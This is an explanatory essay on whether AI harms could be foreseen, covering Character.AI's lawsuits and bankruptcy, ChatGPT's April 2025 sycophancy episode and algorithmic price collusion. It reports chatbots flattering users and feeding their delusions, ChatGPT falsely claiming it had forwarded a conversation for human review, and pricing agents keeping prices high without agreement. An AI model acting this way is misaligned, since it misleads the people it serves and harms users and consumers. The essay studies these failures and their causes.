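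The finding about confiding is less secure than the headlines implied. Only 11.8% of the participants, or about 133 people, named companionship as their main purpose. When Zhang and colleagues classified people by how they described their relationship with the chatbot, 51% counted as using it for companionship, and the link with confiding was no longer statistically significant. The larger figure suggests that many customers used Character.AI for both companionship and role-play, although Karandeep Anand, a former chief executive of the company, insisted that it was mainly a role-play app, according to Futurism's *Billion Dollar AI Company Gives Up on AGI*.

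A one-time survey can't show whether companions make people unhappy or unhappy people seek out companions. Researchers led by Aalto University in Finland came closer by studying social media users over two years with a quasi-experiment, which uses naturally occurring comparison groups when random assignment isn't possible. They found short-term comfort but possible long-term harm to well-being and relationships. In Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, Talayeh Aledavood, one of the researchers, warns that "we don't yet know what these systems are doing to us". People who take up a companion may already be heading into a bad period, and no choice of comparison group can fully rule that out.

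In randomised trials, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted a model's internal activity to vary how much it behaved as if it were seeking a relationship with the user, for example by simulating emotion or gradually revealing things about itself. Over a month, people became more attached to the relationship-seeking versions even as they enjoyed them less, and using the model had no discernible benefit for their psychological or social health.

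This is the strongest evidence that a companion chatbot can retain users without benefiting them. A company that counts returning users would record the month as a success. But the trial found no benefit, not serious damage, so it doesn't support the claim that companions make the average adult ill. It also provides little evidence about children or people in crisis, who are the subject of the lawsuits.

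### Character.AI's lawsuits and bankruptcy

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026) describes a mental breakdown closely tied to his sexual and romantic relationship with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother sued in October 2024, and other families brought similar cases. The company settled several of the lawsuits in early 2026, so no jury decided whether its chatbots had caused the harm.

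In October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots by November 25. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) attributes the decision to the lawsuits and growing pressure from lawmakers.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) summarises the finances that the company's chief executive, Colin Adams, described to the court. Revenue from all sources never exceeded $5.3 million a month, while computing cost $13.8 million a month in 2024. The company cut costs by renting cheaper hardware and adapting models that others had released, and it introduced ads in mid-2025 and in-app purchases in early 2026. It was still losing $8 million to $9 million a month in August 2026. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy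 Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) says that legal costs contributed, but that the business was unsustainable even without them.

404 Media's *'Lobotomized'* reports that users were furious about the ads and about new limits on how much they could chat. The limits make sense given that each message costs the company money, but someone who assumed that the company would always maximise use would not have predicted them.

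The bankruptcy doesn't count against forecasting from incentives. The harmful product never made a profit, but the hope of gain is enough to create an incentive. Shareholders did gain, receiving much of the reported $2.7 billion that Google paid in August 2024 to license Character.AI's technology and rehire its founders. The failure also doesn't prove that companion chatbots can't be profitable. Sacra's *Character.AI unit economics mismatch*, a research report for investors, estimates that Chai reached about $40 million a year in revenue, partly by using smaller and cheaper models.

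A company that is running out of money is also harder to deter. Meta could weigh its income from scam ads against a fine because it could certainly pay one. The winning bids for Character.AI's assets total about $52 million. If a company has only that much, a $500 million penalty deters it no more than a $52 million one, and victims can't collect the difference.

### The sale of users' chats

Character.AI's bankruptcy also put its users' chats up for sale. The company offered bidders its platform and the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Hong (2026) reports in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that the data included internet addresses and the risk scores the company had given users it flagged. Some children had discussed self-harm and eating disorders with characters that posed as therapists.

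The opening bid of $10 million came from Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a firm that had existed for one day when Character.AI chose it. Character.AI tried to keep the firm's backer secret, but the judge made it disclose that the backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment company. The proposed contract did not require the buyer to keep Character.AI's existing privacy protections. Forty-two attorneys general objected, pointing out that Character.AI had told users in its privacy policy that it did not sell their personal information, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026).

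Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid worth over $32 million, and Disney will pay $20 million for certain legal claims and a licence to some of Character.ai's intellectual property. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company denies that it is selling user data to a data buyer. The chats will move with the platform so that adults can keep using their accounts, but no under-18 accounts or data will be transferred. This exclusion meets one of the attorneys general's main demands, though it can't protect children who lied about their age when they signed up. The court has scheduled a hearing on the sales for December 7 and 8.

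Bankrupt companies had tried to sell personal data before. In 2000 Toysmart, a bankrupt online toy shop, tried to sell customer records that included children's names and birthdates, which it had promised never to share. American regulators intervened, and a subsidiary of Disney, Toysmart's majority owner, eventually paid $50,000 to have the records destroyed. In March 2025 the genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt, and states challenged the sale of its customers' DNA data.

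Anyone who knew of these cases could have seen the danger in a company that collected users' secrets and spent more than it earned. The revenue model alone would not have revealed that danger, because many solvent companies also charge $9.99 a month. The danger came from costs that subscriptions could not cover, so a forecaster needed to know the whole business model, including the computing bill and the reliance on investors. Press reports had outlined both by 2023, though the actual figures became public only with the bankruptcy.

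### Three forecasts, three verdicts

The verdict for manipulation that keeps people talking is "both needed". Scheutz described the motive ten years before emotional dependence on Replika was well documented, and 13 years before De Freitas and colleagues tested how companion apps respond when users say goodbye. But he had to assume that machines would become good enough at conversation to exploit affection, which they were not yet in 2012. His forecast only partly matches what happened, because he expected the machine to sell other products. Flourish offers some evidence that a different revenue model changes the outcome, but confidence should be low because Chai and PolyBuzz score so differently despite earning money in similar ways.

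Harm to children in crisis could be predicted from capability alone. The Italian regulator identified the danger a year before Setzer's death by looking at what a chatbot said to young users. Character.AI's finances are still relevant, since a firm that needs to show investors growth has a reason not to check ages. But families have made similar allegations against OpenAI over ChatGPT, a general assistant with a different business model, which suggests that changing how Character.AI charged would not have been enough to prevent the harm.

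The sale of chats is provisionally classed as "neither". In February 2024 the Mozilla Foundation warned that nearly all of the romantic chatbots it had reviewed might share or sell personal data, but the warning was about ordinary commercial use, not bankruptcy. No prominent forecast applied the lesson of Toysmart to companion apps before Character.AI failed. The court has not yet approved the sale, and the feared harm may not occur if the buyer only runs the app as before.

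## The over-agreeable ChatGPT of April 2025

Sycophancy is an AI model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. Users of a companion app may want some flattery, but most people go to ChatGPT for answers, and sycophancy makes those answers worse.

On Thursday, April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users complained almost at once that it praised everything. When one of them mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, the *New York Times* investigation that reported the cafe exchange, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and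 former OpenAI employees.

OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It gave more detail on May 2 in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including one that rewarded the model for the kind of replies that users gave a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The model flattered users, but it also fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

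The update had scored well on OpenAI's tests, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers thought it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's published rules for the model discouraged sycophancy, but the company had no pre-release test for it. Managers gave the trial results more weight than the testers' doubts, a decision the company later called "the wrong call".

OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees told the *Times* that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss it. Four employees said that people in the trial were more likely to come back daily to this version, known internally as HH, than to the others.

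Withdrawing HH did not solve the problem. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, which was also one of "the last couple of" updates that Sam Altman described as too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company didn't want to lose its gains in mathematics, science and coding.

### How training on approval produces flattery

A chatbot begins as a model that predicts the next word in a huge collection of text. Its developer then fine-tunes it on examples of good replies. Next, people show which replies they approve of by comparing pairs or rating single ones, and the developer usually trains a second model, the reward model, to predict what they will like. The chatbot writes replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make replies like the high-scoring ones more likely.

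If people choose the more flattering of two replies even slightly more often than not, the reward model will tend to score flattery higher, and the training can turn a slight preference into a strong habit. In a standard mathematical description of the process,

new odds of flattery = old odds × (p ÷ (1 − p))ᵏ

where p is the share of comparisons that the flattering reply wins, and k measures how hard the training pushes the model away from its starting point. Suppose the model flatters in 20% of its replies, people prefer the flattering reply 55% of the time, and k is 10. The odds rise from 0.25 to about 1.86, so the model now flatters in 65% of its replies.

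Developers combine several rewards in training, and the weight given to each can determine which reply scores higher. Suppose the main reward gives a frank reply 1.0 and a flattering one 0.8, while a reward based on users' thumbs-up ratings gives the frank reply 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. The flattering reply has the higher total once the thumbs-up reward makes up more than a third of the weight, even though neither reward has changed. This is one way that a useful signal could have made ChatGPT over-agreeable in April.

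A company can also introduce flattery after training, when it chooses which version of a model to release. OpenAI compared a few versions of the update on real users, much as social networks test their rankings, so it could have picked a flattering one even if no reward in training favoured flattery.

Recent research suggests that approval is only part of the explanation. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) examined three large collections of human choices between replies. When two replies differed in how agreeable they were, people chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in two of the collections and 52% in the third. Often this was the right choice because the user's claim was valid. But when users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing models, clearly favoured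 the validating reply, while paid annotators in a project on diverse values slightly favoured the other. ChatGPT's thumbs-up ratings are probably more like the website's votes than the annotators' choices.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models after each stage of training. After fine-tuning, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they would show after preference training. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Approval may still have influenced the models indirectly, since developers often fine-tune a model on replies from older chatbots. The findings also concern models' usual level of sycophancy, whereas GPT-4o suddenly became more sycophantic after an update that changed only the later stages of its training. Approval remains a good explanation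 for that sudden increase, but a weaker one for the usual level.

### The technical warnings

In September 2021 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*. She compared an AI developer to a child who has inherited a large company and must hire an adult to run it. Some candidates will do whatever wins the child's approval, even if it is bad for the company. She called their AI equivalents "sycophants", models that "single-mindedly pursue human approval". Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* uses that phrase to define sycophancy. Cotra was thinking mainly of systems far more powerful than GPT-4o.

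Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic measured the behaviour in 2022. They gave models a short biography of a user with certain views, followed by a question from that user to which those views suggested an answer. Some models matched the user's view more than 90% of the time, and larger models did so more often than smaller ones.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, published by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues in October 2023, found sycophancy in five commercial assistants. It also found that people, and the reward models trained on their choices, often preferred a well-written sycophantic reply to a correct one. This is close to what went wrong at OpenAI 18 months later. Anthropic had been testing its models for sycophancy since 2022, so a test was feasible well before April 2025.

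### What OpenAI's income suggested

Flattery was harder to predict from OpenAI's revenue. In May 2023 ChatGPT had no ads, and subscribers paid a flat monthly fee. According to Rappler, Altman told the US Senate that OpenAI was not trying to make people use ChatGPT more. "Actually, we'd love it if they use it less," he said, because the company was short of computer chips. A forecaster who considered only the subscription would have found this plausible, since long chats reduce subscription profits at OpenAI, as they do at companion apps.

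OpenAI's plans for growth meant it could gain from frequent visits despite their cost, because, like Character.AI, it needed investors' money as well as renewals. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company had hired an audience measurement firm in early 2023 to track how often people used ChatGPT. Nick Turley, who later became head of ChatGPT, said this was controversial among researchers who didn't see why usage mattered. By April 2025, the share of users who came back each day or week had become an important measure of success. OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, said the company watches whether people return because it shows that ChatGPT is useful, which is a fair point about most products.

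The closest thing to a warning based on commercial incentives came from inside OpenAI. In 2020 Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research there, was worried about Replika, a companion app that then used OpenAI's technology. She told the *Times* that training chatbots to keep people coming back carried risks, and that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". But she said this in 2025. The 2020 debate took place in internal memos and messages, and it concerned an app that charged for erotic messages, not an assistant that people used for work.

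Later reporting makes the commercial motive look stronger. *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, a *Wall Street Journal* article from December 2025, reports that OpenAI trained GPT-4o on comparisons that ChatGPT showed to users millions of times a day. Early versions that relied heavily on signals from these comparisons hardly improved at science or reasoning. Engineers kept using the signals because users liked the model, although some staff had warned against overusing them. A press report that Low (2025) reposted quotes someone who worked on the model as saying the approach gave daily user numbers a "'wow' bump".

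In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange" over competition and told staff that the newer, safer model wasn't connecting with users. One goal was to raise daily users by 5% by year's end. ChatGPT missed a separate target of a billion weekly users by the same date, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026).

### Comparing companies

If training methods cause sycophancy, companies that sell mainly to businesses should have the problem too. If revenue causes it, it should be worse or last longer at companies that depend on consumers.

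The first prediction holds up well. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) sent 60 messages to 102 models from 17 companies, including Anthropic and Mistral AI, which sell largely to businesses. In each message, a user facing a decision was already leaning one way. Every model gave more arguments for the user's inclination than against it. Sycophancy had not changed significantly since 2024, although companies had competed harder for consumers over that period.

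These tests used developer access, the connection through which businesses build products on a model. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, compared it with the consumer apps. They used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it validated a poster whom other users had judged to be at fault, softened criticism or accepted the poster's slanted account. Another test told the same quarrel from both sides and checked whether the model cleared both people of blame. These are the rates across all the tests:

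| Product | Developer access | Consumer app |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 63.6% | 81.6% |
| Claude | 45.4% | 63.8% |
| DeepSeek | 68.3% | 60.5% |
| Gemini | 47.1% | 57.4% |

This tests the revenue explanation better than a ranking of companies does, because each row compares what one company offers to two groups of customers. In three rows the consumer version is more sycophantic, as the explanation predicts. But the gap is as large for Claude as for ChatGPT, although Anthropic depends much less on consumers than OpenAI does. Google's Gemini has the least sycophantic app of the four, although Google has long earned most of its money from consumers' attention. Klem and Peters could not identify the cause of the gaps. Companies often give their apps extra instructions to be warm, perhaps to keep customers, or perhaps because warmth suits conversation better than it suits software. Some replies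 counted as sycophantic may also have been merely tactful.

Rankings of companies also depend on the test. Klem and Peters note that Gemini was the most sycophantic model on one 2025 benchmark, which measured whether models gave in to a user's mistaken factual claims, but the least sycophantic on another, which measured how much models protected a user's self-image. They also describe a 2026 study by Kirgis and colleagues that scored overt praise in long conversations. GPT-4o scored 1.66 in the ChatGPT app, while its successor, GPT-5, scored 0.78. OpenAI still depended on consumers when it made that improvement, so embarrassment, lawsuits or better training must have outweighed whatever it gained from flattery.

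Whether sycophancy lasts longer at consumer companies is harder to judge, because no business-only supplier is known to have released and then withdrawn a similarly flattering model. The March version of GPT-4o remained ChatGPT's default until OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, more than three months after the withdrawal of HH. OpenAI then wanted to retire GPT-4o but kept it after its fans protested, so consumer demand clearly prolonged the model's life. Fortune (2026) reports that only 0.1% of users, about 100,000 people, still used the model every day when OpenAI finally set a retirement date of February 13, 2026.

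### Whether people want flattery, and what it does to them

The revenue explanation holds only if flattery brings customers back. Conlon and Schwardmann tested this with 1,500 people, who each made ten decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Some consulted an ordinary chatbot, which was already sycophantic, and others consulted one instructed to be more so. People found the more flattering chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again.

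This seems to contradict OpenAI's trial, in which people returned to HH more often, but both results could be right. People who already get plenty of agreement may not want more of it in an economics exercise, but may enjoy it when they talk about their own ideas and troubles. The flattering chatbot in the experiment was also more sycophantic than any of the 102 models on the market. HH also seems to have been too sycophantic for many people, since its most vocal users hated it within hours.

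In the experiment, the ordinary chatbot also brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. Most of the 249 experts whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had expected a sycophantic chatbot to push people further towards what they already wanted to do. The ordinary chatbot took the user's side but still supplied facts and some opposing arguments, and people seem to have allowed for its bias. The more flattering chatbot had almost none of this benefit, so flattery did make the advice worse.

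Other experiments found more harm. Myra Cheng and colleagues (2026) had people discuss a real conflict from their lives with an AI model. Those who talked to a sycophantic model became less willing to make amends than those who talked to one that challenged them. Conlon and Schwardmann object that this comparison doesn't show whether an ordinary chatbot is worse than no chatbot. However, people have more reason to justify themselves in a quarrel than in an investment exercise, and they may correct less for flattery when they badly want to believe it.

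A chatbot's memory can make sycophancy worse. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models and found that placing a matching profile of the user just before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points. Companies still have a commercial reason to add memory, because a chatbot that stores details about its user is harder to replace.

### Delusions and lawsuits

Some users came to believe the ideas ChatGPT praised. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with it. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. In May 2025, ChatGPT convinced Allan Brooks, a recruiter in Toronto, that he had made a mathematical discovery that threatened the internet and that the fate of the world depended on him.

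Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, analysed Brooks's transcripts, which run to more than a million words, in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025). When Brooks realised the truth after nearly a month, he asked ChatGPT to report itself. It replied that it had sent the conversation to OpenAI for human review, but it had no way to do that. Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support staff, who explained how to change the name ChatGPT called him. After he protested, they sent a general message about errors and suggested that he give bad replies a thumbs-down.

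Adler also found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. The episode took place after OpenAI withdrew HH, so the April update can't have been the whole problem. Brooks would have looked like an unusually loyal customer in a count of returning users.

These cases don't show how often ChatGPT causes delusions, since some of its hundreds of millions of users would have become ill anyway. After GPT-5 came out, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Without a comparable figure for people who don't use chatbots, nobody can say how many of them ChatGPT made worse.

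The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. The company acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. In November 2025 lawyers filed seven more suits on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. The suits allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and manipulative, according to an Associated Press story summarised on the Japanese website 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう. OpenAI called the cases heartbreaking and said it was reviewing the claims.

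More suits followed in 2026, and their claims remain allegations:

- In July a suit accused ChatGPT of feeding the religious delusions of an Alabama woman who later took her own life, as Dupré (2026), in *You Are Not Delusional... You Are Prophetic*, reported. Another, which Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes, alleged that ChatGPT had deepened a man's delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide.
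- On October 14 eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, with many claims that echo those against Meta, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*.
- Two days later Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the plaintiffs, announced three suits, one of them over the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon.

KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* reported that at the beginning of December, families were still waiting for a San Francisco court to decide whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible. The suits may matter to forecasters because they could force OpenAI to disclose how its managers weighed user return rates against the testers' doubts.

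### What could have been foreseen

Ordinary sycophancy was predictable from capability alone, if capability includes how a model behaves after training. Sharma and colleagues described the mechanism 18 months before the April update. Models from companies with very different customers are all sycophantic, so a different revenue model would probably have made little difference to whether the problem appeared.

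The verdict on OpenAI's decision to release HH is "both needed", with low confidence. Public facts about subscriptions and investors gave a forecaster reason to expect OpenAI to choose whichever version brought people back. To predict that this version would flatter users, the forecaster also needed the findings of Sharma's team on people's preferences. Krueger identified the people at risk and the mechanism, but that warning was not public at the time and concerned another company's product. The gap between apps and developer access is some evidence that a different source of income would have changed the outcome, but Claude's gap is as wide as ChatGPT's.

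Neither verdict covers the delusions, because Cotra, Perez and Sharma wrote about models that seek approval or give biased answers, not about users who lose touch with reality. Krueger came closer in 2020, when she tested how OpenAI's model answered questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She could have found this without knowing how anyone would charge for the model's answers.

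## Pricing software and collusion

A flattering chatbot mostly harms the person who uses it. Pricing software can harm people who never touch it, because shops, petrol stations and landlords use it to decide what their customers pay. Sellers in most markets would earn more if they all charged more, but competition law forbids them to agree on prices. In *Artificial Intelligence & Collusion* (2015), the law professors Ariel Ezrachi and Maurice Stucke warned that software might keep prices high even if sellers had agreed on nothing. They described four ways in which computers could help:

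| Type | What happens | Legal position, in their view |
|---|---|---|
| Messenger | People agree to fix prices and use software to carry out the plan | Illegal |
| Hub and spoke | Competitors all let one supplier's algorithm determine their prices | Depends on purpose and effect |
| Predictable agent | Each firm separately designs software that reacts to rivals in a predictable way | Possibly illegal, if the firm meant to change the market |
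| Autonomous machine | Each firm's software works out for itself how to maximise profit | Unclear, since nobody agreed to or intended anything |

The messenger type of collusion already existed. In 2015 the US Justice Department charged sellers of posters on Amazon with writing code to carry out a price-fixing agreement. The hub and autonomous machine types were closer to real forecasts.

### Why collusion is hard to sustain

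Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road. Each earns 6 a week while both keep prices high. If one undercuts the other, it earns 10 that week, but its rival then cuts prices too, and both earn 4 a week from then on.

Let d be the weight a station puts on next week's profit compared with this week's. Keeping prices high is worth 6 + 6d + 6d² + …, which adds up to 6 ÷ (1 − d). Undercutting is worth 10 + 4d ÷ (1 − d). High prices last if the first sum is at least as large as the second, which means

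d ≥ (10 − 6) ÷ (10 − 4), or about 0.67

The formula assumes that the rival notices a price cut at once. Under that assumption collusion looks easy, because most businesses care about next week nearly as much as this one. If the rival takes n weeks to respond, the undercutter earns 10 in each of those weeks, and the condition becomes dⁿ ≥ 0.67. With d at 0.95, high prices last if the rival responds within seven weeks, but not if it takes eight.

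Software can respond to a price cut in minutes. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023) explains that this leaves an undercutter so little time to profit that firms have less reason to try. A fast program that matches price cuts would be enough to discourage undercutting, and automatic pricing was already common online in 2015. But the stations still have to settle on a high price without talking, and a program that learns might offer a new way to do that.

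### Learning algorithms in simulated markets

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulates a market in which pairs of algorithms compete. The algorithms use Q-learning, a simple form of trial and error. Each algorithm can charge one of 15 prices and stores what both firms charged in the previous period, which gives 225 possible combinations. For each combination, it estimates how profitable each price would be. It picks prices at random at first, then increasingly picks the one with the highest estimate. The algorithms start with no information about the market, cannot communicate and have no instruction to collude.

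With two firms, profits rose 85% of the way from the competitive level to the level a monopolist would earn. With three firms they rose 64% of the way, and with four, 56%. When the researchers forced one algorithm to cut its price for a single period, the other cut its price in response, and in most cases prices returned to their earlier level within five to seven periods. The forced cut lost money overall in more than 95% of cases. When the researchers gave future profits much less weight, by lowering d from 0.95 to 0.35, profits rose only 16% of the way to the monopoly level, much as the theory predicts.

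Critics object that such algorithms learn far too slowly to matter. At one typical setting, they needed about 850,000 periods to settle, which would take eight years if a shop changed its prices every five minutes. Calvano and colleagues reply that profits start to rise long before then, and that a firm could train its software in a simulation first. They tested the second idea by giving trained algorithms new opponents. The profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%, then mostly recovered in less than a tenth of the original training time. But that still took thousands of periods, so a shop would have to wait weeks or months.

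The market was also very simple. Random swings in demand still left the profit gain at 70% to 80%, but a competitor that entered and left at random cut it to below 60%. The researchers tested these complications one at a time, while a real market has all of them at once.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) re-examined this result in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*. Their findings cast doubt on the explanation but not on the high prices. They trained 1,024 pairs of algorithms, stopped the learning and then forced price changes. The response to a price cut looked the same as before, but a price increase set off the same price war, although a cartel has no reason to punish a member for charging more. They also calculated that an algorithm could earn 17.5% more on average by switching from its routine to the most profitable strategy. The algorithms kept prices high because they had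 stopped experimenting without finding the more profitable strategy.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also found that the effect shrank when the algorithms had more prices to choose from. On a scale from 0 (competitive) to 1 (monopoly), prices averaged 0.64 with 15 options and 0.23 with 200. Calvano and colleagues found a 70% profit gain even with 100 options, though they measured profits instead of prices and trained the algorithms until their behaviour settled. Real sellers can usually choose among hundreds of prices, so the 15-price results probably overstate the danger.

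Customers pay the same whether or not a threat supports the price, but the difference matters to a regulator, who might search the code for a rule that punishes competitors for cutting prices and find none. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) reports that much simpler pricing methods can also produce high prices without threats. A firm that ignores its competitors when it studies its own sales can underestimate how many customers it would lose by charging more.

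### Language models as pricing agents

A language model doesn't need hundreds of thousands of rounds of practice, which largely answers the objection about speed. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two copies of GPT-4 set prices in nearly the same simulated market. They ran the experiment 42 times, for 300 periods each. Every period, each agent saw both firms' recent prices and its own sales and profits, and wrote notes for its next turn. They instructed each agent to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion.

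The agents set prices above the competitive level under both sets of instructions the researchers tried. One set repeated that profit mattered most, and the other mentioned that a lower price usually sells more. Agents given the first set charged more and earned close to what a monopolist would. When asked, these agents also answered that lower prices sell more, so the wording changed their behaviour without giving them new information.

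The notes contained warnings about price wars, and Fish and colleagues tested whether these had any effect. They rewound the simulation, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and ran it again. The agent then set higher prices. The main results also held with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model.

In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026), Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues studied a more competitive market, in which the products are identical and the cheapest seller gets every customer. They paired seven conventional learning algorithms with each other and with themselves. After ten million periods, prices in 25 of the 28 pairings were near the competitive level. Two language models that received each other's prices and the full history could keep prices high in the same market. Models that received only summaries of their own results, and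 revised their prices every 25 periods, competed and drove prices down.

The second type of model also earned about 71% of the combined profit when it faced several slower conventional algorithms, mainly by undercutting them. A seller may therefore adopt a language model to compete harder. The profit motive was the same in all these experiments, so it can't explain why only some ended in high prices. Much of the difference came from the information available to the software.

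*Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) points out that most of these simulations have only two sellers. Collusion is harder with more sellers. But companies have begun to use generative AI for pricing. Fish and colleagues cite Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace, as examples.

### Petrol stations in Germany

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024), a study of German petrol stations, provides the best evidence from a real market. Pricing software became widely available to the stations in 2017, but nobody published a list of which ones bought it. The researchers inferred adoption from sudden shifts in a station's behaviour, such as more frequent price changes and faster reactions to rivals. About a fifth of stations showed at least two such shifts within four weeks, mostly in the summer of 2017.

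Stations that adopt software may differ from others in ways that also affect their profits. The researchers therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted it to gauge whether the brand's headquarters was encouraging adoption. A decision at headquarters is less likely to reflect conditions at any one station.

The researchers estimate that adopting the software raised a station's margin, the gap between its price and its costs, by about 15%. Stations with no local competitor saw no increase. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted the software, in which case they rose by almost 40%. Better demand forecasts should raise a lone station's margin too, so this pattern suggests that the software weakened competition. Clark and Ershov, two of the researchers, add that after adopting it, stations became more likely to match a rival's price cut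 immediately, but no more likely to follow a price increase.

These percentages apply to the margin, not the price. If a station makes 8 cents on a litre that costs €1.50, a 40% rise in its margin adds about 3 cents. The estimates have also changed. An earlier working paper by Assad and colleagues put them at 9% overall and 28% where there were two stations and both adopted the software. The researchers couldn't see whose software each station used, so neighbouring stations may have had separate programs that learned to avoid price cuts, or they may all have bought from one supplier.

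### RealPage

RealPage, a Texas company, supplied many competing landlords with software that recommends rents. Landlords have a reason to keep paying for such software only if it adds more to their income than it costs. Vendors of pricing software advertise on that basis, and Clark and Ershov note that the 15% gain in Germany is in line with what vendors claim elsewhere.

A supplier of pricing software can raise a landlord's income honestly, for example by predicting which flats will be hard to fill. A supplier with many customers in one city can also raise their incomes by advising them all to increase rents together. Suppose a landlord has 100 flats at $2,000 a month and fills 95 of them, for an income of $190,000. If he alone raises the rent to $2,100, tenants go elsewhere, he fills only 88 flats, and his income falls to $184,800. If the other landlords raise their rents too, he fills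 93 flats and his income rises to $195,300.

The Justice Department said that RealPage's software used confidential data from competing landlords to set rents, and that some of its features limited rent cuts or aligned competitors' prices. The department also said that RealPage hosted meetings where rival property managers shared sensitive information.

On November 24, 2025, the Justice Department announced a proposed settlement that would bar RealPage from using confidential data from a landlord's competitors to recommend rents. The company could still train its models on such data if the data were at least 12 months old. It would also have to remove or redesign the features that limited rent cuts and accept a court-appointed monitor. Rico (2025) reported that RealPage would pay no damages and admit no wrongdoing. The law firm Taft, in *RealPage, DOJ, and the New "Rules" of Algorithmic Rent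 Pricing*, told landlords they could carry on mostly as usual. That may be true for landlords, who can still buy the software, but RealPage would lose the current information about competing landlords that made its product unusual.

Renters began suing RealPage and about 50 large landlords in late 2022. Strupp (2026) reports in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* that a federal court has approved settlements in that case. The fund totals $359,925,000, and the companies deny wrongdoing, according to the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*. Landlords have also settled with governments. LivCor, owned by the investment firm Blackstone, agreed to pay nine states $7 million (Law360, *Blackstone's LivCor Cuts $7M Rent-Fixing Deal With 9 States*), and two other landlords agreed to pay the District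 of Columbia $9.3 million, Law360 reported.

These cases settled without a court deciding whether the software raised rents, or by how much, so the evidence of harm is weaker than it is for German petrol.

### A shared supplier and software that learns alone

Landlords supplied the data for RealPage's software, and people designed the features the government objected to, so the software didn't have to learn to collude on its own. A consultant with a telephone and a spreadsheet could have offered a slower version of the same service. The algorithms in Calvano's simulations, by contrast, had no common adviser or confidential data and learned to collude using only past prices and their own profits.

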